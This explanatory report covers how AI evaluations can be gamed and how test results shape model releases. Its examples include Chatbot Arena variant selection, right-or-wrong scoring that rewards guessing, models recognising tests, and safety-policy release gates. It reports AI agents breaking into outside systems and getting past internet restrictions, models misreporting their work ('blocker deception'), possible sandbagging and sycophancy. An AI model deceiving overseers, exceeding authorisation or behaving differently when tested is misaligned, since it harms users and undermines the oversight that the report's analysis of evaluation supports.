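When a developer picks the checkpoint with the highest score, that score is partly due to luck. This does little harm inside a company that tests the checkpoint again, but if the score goes on a public leaderboard, customers and investors can see the inflated result.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a request, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

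$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

*The Leaderboard Illusion* covers 2 million of these contests, with 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers found that some developers entered many unreleased variants under false names and published only one variant's score. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Google tested ten variants in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants later released a model that took second place.

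To see how much luck alone can add, suppose that all 27 variants are equally good. Each has the same true level $\mu$, and its measured score is $\mu+\sigma Z_k$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $Z_k$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The expected score of the winner is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k\,(\mu+\sigma Z_k)\right]=\mu+\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 27\,z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{26}\,dz\;\approx\;\mu+2.0\,\sigma$$

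Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. The highest-scoring variant therefore scores about two standard deviations above its true level, although it is no better than the other 26. This gap grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 1.5 standard deviations for ten to 2.2 for fifty.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, which means that $\sigma$ is about 10. The best of 27 equally good variants would therefore gain about 20 points from luck. That can move a model up several places, since four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

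LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of the study. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it says that any developer can test as many variants as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It also says that it helped Cohere, which employs several of the study's authors, test nine unreleased models. LMArena is right that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who picks the highest score benefits from that kind of error.

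LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. As LMArena notes, the result depends on how much the scores vary, and the researchers chose that value themselves. LMArena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which then shrinks as people cast new votes. If a developer picks a winner on the basis of $n$ votes and $m$ new votes follow, all with equal weight, the average inflation that remains is roughly

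$$2.0\,\sigma\,\frac{n}{n+m}$$

A score that is initially inflated by 20 points is inflated by only 10 once the number of votes has doubled. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in, if the developer tested more than ten variants in parallel. This should help, although the press may have reported the launch by then.

In its first reply to the study, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, answered that this skips the main issue, which is that developers can still enter dozens of variants and choose which one to release based on their scores.

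Variants also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead can be real. If their true levels have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the expected real share of the lead is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, or half when $\tau$ equals $\sigma$. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that noise alone would rarely produce. LMArena is therefore right that private testing helps developers find their best model, if "best" means the one its visitors prefer.

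### Learning the test's format

A developer can raise a score without seeing any test questions by training the model on the kinds of request the test contains. Chatbot Arena has an unusual mix of requests because many of its visitors are programmers. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

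Developers whose models appear often on the site can collect many of these requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. To test how much the data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of Arena data. They then used GPT-4o to judge the copies against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site.

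| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on requests from LMArena more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell slightly. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so the experiment does not measure performance on the live site. That is a fair reason not to assume an equally large gain there, but the experiment still shows that training on one site's requests can greatly improve performance on similar requests without adding general knowledge. Some of that improvement may be useful, since people who make such requests would probably prefer the new responses. But the score is misleading if a hospital or a law firm takes it as a sign of general quality.

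### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A model can also adapt to the way a test awards points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this helps explain why models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance, however small $p$ is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a one in 365 chance of earning the point.

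Suppose two models take a test with 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. The first model answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and averages 70, but also gives about 30 wrong answers. A developer that keeps whichever version scores higher will keep the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, the test deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer and still gives zero for "I don't know". The expected score for answering is then

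$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering is worthwhile when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by $1-t$, which is positive, gives

$$p(1-t)-(1-p)t>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p-t>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>t$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3 points, the honest model in the example still scores 60, while the model that guesses falls to 60 + 10 − 90 = −20.

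Special tests for hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will be enough. A developer may improve its model on one such test and lose points on all the others. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine use right-or-wrong scoring and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a passable response that contains a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to change their scoring.

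The mathematics establishes that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but it can't establish how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers optimising for such scores. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, provide some evidence from training. They report that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards often makes a model's confidence less accurate and leads it to give more wrong answers on other kinds of problems. In their alternative, the model also states its confidence $q$, and the reward includes a penalty equal to the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). The expected penalty is

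$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$$

This is smallest when $q=p$, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues found that this method improved accuracy and the reliability of the stated confidence.

Right-or-wrong scoring also gives no credit for asking a question. If an exam on drug doses accepts only a number, an assistant that asks for the child's weight scores zero, while one that names a typical dose is sometimes right. A company could raise its assistant's score on such an exam while making it do worse on the hospital's test. A penalty for wrong answers would reduce the incentive to guess, but asking would earn points only if the scoring rules counted it as a correct response.

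### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better during the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI. Its 2025 paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, describes experiments that placed models in artificial situations where lying or sabotage could help them reach a goal. The researchers also read the reasoning the models wrote before acting, and counted how often a model wrote that it was being tested.

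In an experimental OpenAI training run that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, the share of responses that mentioned a test rose from 2.0% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. The run included no safety training, so training a model to be more capable can apparently be enough to make a developer's safety tests less reliable. This was a single run, however, and other training methods may have a different effect.

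Further experiments on o3 established that reasoning about being in a test makes the model less likely to act covertly. If a model misbehaves at rate $b$ when it doesn't recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does, the rate that testers measure is

$$m=(1-r)\,b$$

where $r$ is the share of tests it recognises. With $b$ at 10%, a rise in $r$ from 2.0% to 20.6% lowers the measured rate from 9.8% to 7.9%. The developer would see misbehaviour fall by about a fifth, although the model would behave no better in ordinary use.

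In the same study, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to avoid covert actions, and the measured rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. By the same formula, recognition alone could explain this drop only if the model recognised about 97% of the tests after training, but it mentioned being tested in just 4.5% of responses. The training therefore probably changed the model's behaviour somewhat. However, nobody knows the true value of $r$, because models can recognise a test without saying so. Apollo Research concludes that recognition may account for part of the improvement.

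*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper Apollo Research announced in July 2026, found that the reinforcement learning in commercial training makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. New questions can expose contamination, and a second test can expose a lucky score, but neither solves this problem, because the model may recognise the new test too. A developer that relies on test results for a release decision also needs evidence from ordinary use.

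### Whether private tests would help

To limit contamination, Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's questions secret but making its design public, including what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They draw on economic models in which people who don't know exactly how a judge will score them have less reason to game the score and more reason to spread their effort. But outsiders can't check secret questions for errors like those in SWE-bench, and they have to trust an evaluator that may also sell services to the companies it ranks. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

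Dave and colleagues used their computer simulation of the evaluation market to compare public and private benchmarks. Each simulated model has an ability level in each of six areas, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark gives each area a weight, and customers weight the areas according to their own needs. The researchers measured the gap between a model's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark. In ten runs where language models made the companies' decisions, switching all 13 benchmarks from public to private narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In 50 runs with fixed decision rules, the switch narrowed the gap on nine.

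The gap can widen because private questions in the simulation measure a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. If $c$ lists a model's abilities and $w$ lists the benchmark's weights, the switch changes the score by approximately

$$\Delta s = c\cdot\left(w_{\text{private}}-w_{\text{public}}\right)$$

The clinical benchmark mainly tests knowledge, but the simulated developers have invested more in reasoning because the full set of benchmarks rewards it more. Suppose a model has an ability of 0.6 in knowledge and 0.8 in reasoning, and the private version moves 0.2 of the weight from knowledge to reasoning. The score rises by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.04, but a clinic that needs medical knowledge is no more satisfied. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only whether the benchmarks were secret, this pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened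 in 40% to 70% of runs.

Dave and colleagues present these results as hypotheses and say that the simulation does not predict any real market. They chose the benchmark weights by hand and calculated customer satisfaction with a formula instead of measuring it in real customers. The results also depend on which benchmarks are in the set. When the simulation started with a benchmark of specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in runs with fixed rules. Field evidence would require a real benchmark with public and private versions, an analysis of which abilities each version rewards, and data on how satisfied customers are with the models it ranks.

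## How can a test result stop, delay or reshape a release?

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first policy in which an AI company tied release decisions to tests for dangerous abilities. Other leading companies followed with their own. Obsolete's May 2025 article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the core idea of these policies. The developer tests whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a bioweapon, and uses the results to assign the model a risk level. The developer promises not to release the model if the risk is too high, until it has adequate protections.

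### From threshold to sign-off

These policies create a release gate, a set of conditions that a model must meet before release. The gate starts with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or hold a model back. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A model rated High requires safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also requires them during development because it could do damage before it is released.

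The table shows how GPT-6.2 Astra went through the gate. OpenAI introduced the model in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Sol, a more efficient model for everyday work. The blogger Zvi quotes the relevant passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Step | What OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Set a capability threshold | Defined a High level for AI self-improvement |
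| Test for it | Ran five tests, such as finding out why research experiments had failed and speeding up the training of a small language model |
| Judge the results | Decided that the model meets the threshold |
| Add safeguards | Expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment for internal training and testing |
| Test the safeguards | Found that the model resisted jailbreaks (requests designed to get around its refusals) less well, and adjusted what it refuses |
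| Sign off | Released the model, but planned to give a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small approved group |

GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach the High level for self-improvement, so two models released together can receive different ratings. But test scores don't always make it obvious which rating a model should get. In biology, OpenAI's own tests suggested that GPT-6.2 Astra had improved very little since GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. Two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Zvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. OpenAI rated it High in biology and began preparing for a model that reaches Critical.

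Someone has to decide from such mixed evidence whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's policy at that time gave the decision to its chief executive and a responsible scaling officer. The people who approve a release therefore include some who are also responsible for the company's revenue.

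### Showing a danger and ruling it out

A developer also needs a rule for inconclusive tests. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards if novices who use its model complete at least twice as many steps of a laboratory procedure as novices who don't. It runs a trial, which gives a 95% confidence interval for this ratio, from $a$ to $b$. There are three possible outcomes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
a\ge 2:&\quad \text{the trial shows the danger}\\
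b<2:&\quad \text{the trial rules the danger out}\\
a<2\le b:&\quad \text{the trial does neither}
\end{aligned}
$$

If the estimate is 1.5 and the interval runs from 1.0 to 2.2, the trial neither demonstrates the danger nor rules it out. A company that acts only on a demonstrated danger would release the model without the extra safeguards, while a company that acts unless it has ruled the danger out would add them.

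The choice of rule also affects how carefully a company tests. If the company has to rule the danger out, it has a reason to pay for a larger trial. With four times as many participants and the same estimate, the interval would shrink to about 1.2 to 1.8, and the company could release the model without the safeguards. If it acts only on a demonstrated danger, it might prefer a small, noisy trial that is unlikely to demonstrate one.

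Acting on a possibility can also make sense when the possible harm is much larger than the cost of prevention. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous, $L$ the loss that safeguards would then prevent, and $C$ their cost. The safeguards are worthwhile when

$$pL>C\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

If they cost $10 million and could prevent a loss of $10 billion, a probability above one in a thousand is enough to justify them. In practice, nobody knows $p$ or $L$ this precisely. The confidence interval doesn't determine $p$, because it accounts only for chance variation. If the participants used the model badly, or if the model performed below its ability, its true effect could be larger than $b$.

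When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters against requests for help with biological and similar weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, but could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. As Obsolete notes, Anthropic did rule out that the model needed the next level, ASL-4, although it had dropped an earlier promise to define that level in detail first.

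OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a virtual computer. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the safeguards for that level. OpenAI described the rating as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies released these products widely, so the ratings changed the safeguards but, as far as outsiders can tell, not the launch dates. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 protections on the same day as Opus 4. This suggests that the test results mattered, because a general wish to look careful would have applied to both models. But a company can hardly build and test such filters between the last evaluation and the launch, so Anthropic must have started on them earlier,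 when it expected some future model to need them. The results for Opus 4 probably determined only which model got them first.

### Access for selected partners

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic judged a broad release irresponsible because the model's cybersecurity abilities were so advanced. It gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could get ahead before other developers had equally capable models. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had demonstrated a danger, whereas it had acted on Opus 4 because it could not rule one out.

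The decision to pause seemed to go against Anthropic's commercial interests, which makes it better evidence of a real concern than a decision that cost the company no money. In a blog post the next day, *Dario's weird race to the top*, Bau (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was earning large and growing revenue from coding agents and competing fiercely with OpenAI. He expected Wall Street and the national security establishment to press for a quick end to the pause.

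But restricting access can also benefit a company by attracting attention, suggesting that its model is unusually powerful and, if it is short of chips, reducing the number of users it has to serve. A chip shortage alone would not explain why Anthropic built the programme around defence, since it could have raised the price or started a waiting list. The choice of partners therefore fits the cybersecurity results better than a chip shortage. The size of the system card is weaker evidence, because Anthropic both wrote the card and made the judgement it supports.

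The April results led Anthropic to restrict one model but did not stop it from developing and releasing others in the same line. A photograph from 10 June in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* shows the Claude Fable 5 logo on a phone. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article from a Bulgarian news site, reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

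### A release with some abilities restricted

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. According to Reuters, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

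Two days later, OpenAI began the release. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a rollout first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full abilities. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers OpenAI's own tests of capabilities and safeguards, and tests by Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

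OpenAI may have had reasons for this caution other than the Critical rating. In July, hundreds of its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems while working on a cybersecurity test, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Mint. That gave OpenAI reason to tighten its internal controls whatever rating Astra received. The few days between the first organisations' access and everyone else's are also weak evidence that the rating mattered, because companies often release products in stages to manage demand. The restrictions on cybersecurity features are stronger evidence, because they apply to the field in which Astra was rated Critical and leave most of the product available, as one would expect if the rating shaped the release.

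The break-in and the tests are also hard to separate as causes. The agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the incident provided evidence about what OpenAI's models could do. OpenAI then based a new evaluation on it, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48% of cases when tested without its public safeguards. Astra did so in 0%. This is a large improvement, but Astra might still do it occasionally. If OpenAI had run 100 cases, for example, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

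### A model that got worse in two ways

OpenAI planned to follow Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it said it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also more often pushed ahead without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. But it was better at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, and it showed less of what OpenAI calls laziness.

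The reduction in laziness and the failure to ask for permission may be connected. If an agent has to update a customer database and finds that its password has expired, a lazy agent will give up, but a persistent one might finish the job with a colleague's password it found in a shared folder. Training that rewards only finished jobs encourages the persistent agent's behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that staying within scope trades off against avoiding laziness. A developer that looked only at an average of all its scores might have released GPT-6.1. OpenAI evidently had minimum standards for honesty and authorisation that a model had to meet regardless of its gains elsewhere.

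Jain's account is more credible than a general appeal to safety because it specifies which abilities got worse and which improved. The timing was also commercially awkward, since the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company has launched models before. OpenAI added that GPT-6.1 was not one of the models whose training it had paused the week before, after an agent got past its internet restrictions.

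The timing could also have a political explanation. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for a slowdown. OpenAI therefore had reason to hold back a model it might otherwise have released. Delaying the release was also easier because customers could continue to use GPT-6 Astra.

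The *Wall Street Journal*, CBS News and Beaumont all rely on Jain for the company's explanation, so the number of news reports does not make it more certain. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) repeats a similar report from the *New York Times*. None of these accounts gives the scores or the minimum OpenAI required.

The explanation is probably a combination of the test result and public pressure. GPT-6.1 had become more likely to exceed its authorisation, the same kind of behaviour that had caused OpenAI's public incidents. Those incidents could have made the company stricter, so that in September it rejected a result it would have accepted in June. In that case, both the result and the public pressure were necessary.

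GPT-6.2 offers a partial check on how strict OpenAI was. Its system card appeared on 17 November, between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have launched. According to the passages Zvi quotes, both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially tests of agents at work. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and the card has a page headed "Blocker Deception". OpenAI therefore released GPT-6.2 with a weakness that resembles one of its two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. Without scores for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell whether the weakness was much smaller this time, whether OpenAI accepted it because the model stayed within its authorisation, or whether OpenAI lowered its standard.

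### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays at once. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes its passage on delayed releases but treats those delays as part of the six-week delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* correctly describes the release delays and the six-week delay as separate decisions.

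| Decision | Stated reason | Test result behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not yet good enough | Yes, a finding that the classifiers fell below Anthropic's standard |
| Limit internal use of a frontier model | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | None named |
| Move pre-training of the next model from November to January | Better security and alignment | None named; Amodei calls the delay proactive |

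A misuse classifier is a program that detects harmful requests or responses so that the developer can block them. Amodei writes that Anthropic's classifiers were not yet at the standard it believes more capable models require. The reason the standard has to rise can be put in a simple formula. If people make $N$ harmful requests, the classifier blocks a share $s$ of them, and each request that gets through causes harm $h$ on average, the total harm is

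$$H=N(1-s)h$$

Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests, and a new model would make each request that gets through four times as harmful. To keep $H$ the same, the classifier has to block 98.75%, so that the share getting through falls from 5% to 1.25%. A classifier that was good enough for the old model can therefore fail the gate for the new one.

This decision fits the gate well because Amodei names what fell short, what Anthropic held back and what has to improve before it can go ahead. He does not name the models or give any scores in that passage. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. The pause may have started after those releases, or it may have delayed some of them. Amodei says the company pushed back some launches,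 but outsiders can't measure the delay without model names and dates.

The six-week delay has less to do with test results, because it applies to pre-training, before there was a model to test. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific security incident or concern prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training its next generation of models, was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those issues are also safety findings, but they concern the company's computers, and Mathur does not present them as the reason for the delay.

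Amodei had also wanted to slow down for some time. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents, disclosed between July and September, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Any of these could have contributed to the delay, as could the November elections, after which Democrats were preparing to take over Congress and make AI regulation a priority.

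Another possible cause is that the restricted computing clusters Anthropic was setting up to protect its most sensitive models from theft weren't ready in November. In that case, it might have had to postpone training even without a change in policy. There is no direct evidence of this, but it is hard to tell from outside whether a company chose to wait for more secure computers or had to wait because they were late.

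*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay does seem to be a sacrifice, although smaller-scale research continued and Anthropic had just released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. That sacrifice makes it more likely that the company takes safety seriously in general, but it can't show that a particular test result caused the delay.

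### Who can check a developer's account

In each of these cases, the developer chose the standard, judged whether the model or its safeguards met it, and decided how much to publish. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from researchers. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by scope and authorisation, and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported holding the model back, but said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

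Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix the underlying cause. His warning applies to OpenAI's new evaluation, so an outsider would need different tests and access to the model to confirm that it had become safer.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making that decision. Under Amodei's proposed legislation, government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could block a release or even internal use if they judged the risks unacceptable. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory tests but doubts that a bad result would have consequences, and wants Anthropic to explain how it would.

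Developers have started to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which Zvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

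These terms could give outsiders a second source on why a company held a model back. But OpenAI signed the agreements seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 and one day before it published the system card for GPT-6.2, so the evaluators could not observe either decision as it was made.

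## When have developers gone ahead despite a warning result?

Developers sometimes release a model after being warned about a problem with it. Outsiders rarely learn what the warning was or why it didn't stop the release. OpenAI gave an unusually full account of one such decision after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

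The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose the total reward $R$ is a weighted average of the main signal $m$ and user approval $u$:

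$$R=(1-w)\,m+w\,u$$

A candid response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid response earns the higher reward when

$$(1-w)(0.8-0.6)>w\,(0.9-0.5)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w<\tfrac{1}{3}$$

If two changes each add 0.2 to $w$, the weight of user approval, the candid response still scores higher with either change alone. Together they raise $w$ to 0.4, and training starts to favour flattery. The numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights, but the problem affects any team that tests its changes one at a time.

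OpenAI tested the combined model before the launch. The table shows the evidence OpenAI had, including an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version so that the company can compare it with the old one.

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No problem mentioned |
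| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Conversations with the model | Some felt its behaviour was slightly off |

The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI did not include a test for sycophancy in its launch decision.

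OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update, but the numbers were favourable. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, then used the same kind of rating, among other measures, to judge the result. If people rate flattery more highly, a flattering model does well in both training and the test. The ratings also came too early to capture some of the harm. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up that evening and regret trusting it after quitting their job. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

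The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Obsolete reports that days before the rollback, an OpenAI employee had boasted on X that the company had never shipped an update to its main 4o line so quickly. This suggests that OpenAI valued speed, but it doesn't show that haste caused the mistake.

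### Where the chain broke

The first of the six links from a result to a change was already weak. Nobody had tested for sycophancy before the launch, so the only warning was an impression that testers could not quite name. That impression reached the people who made the decision, but the third link failed because they gave it less weight than the A/B test. Neither the decision nor the product changed. After the launch, complaints and usage data led to a rollback within days. OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for either version, so outsiders can't tell how large the problem was or confirm that the older model was better.

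A vague warning from testers may justify another test even if it doesn't justify cancelling a release. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and if testers had felt uneasy about most of them, their unease this time would have meant little. OpenAI does not say how often that happened. It describes the choice as one between launching the update and withholding it, but it could have delayed the launch for a few days to find out what was bothering the testers. For example, it could have given the old and new versions the same 200 bad plans and counted how often each version praised them.

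OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. Until then, its evaluations of hallucination and deception had mostly tracked progress and had not directly blocked launches. The company promised to treat these problems, along with reliability and personality, as possible grounds for stopping a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process
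- in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations, which it had not done this time because it expected the change to be subtle

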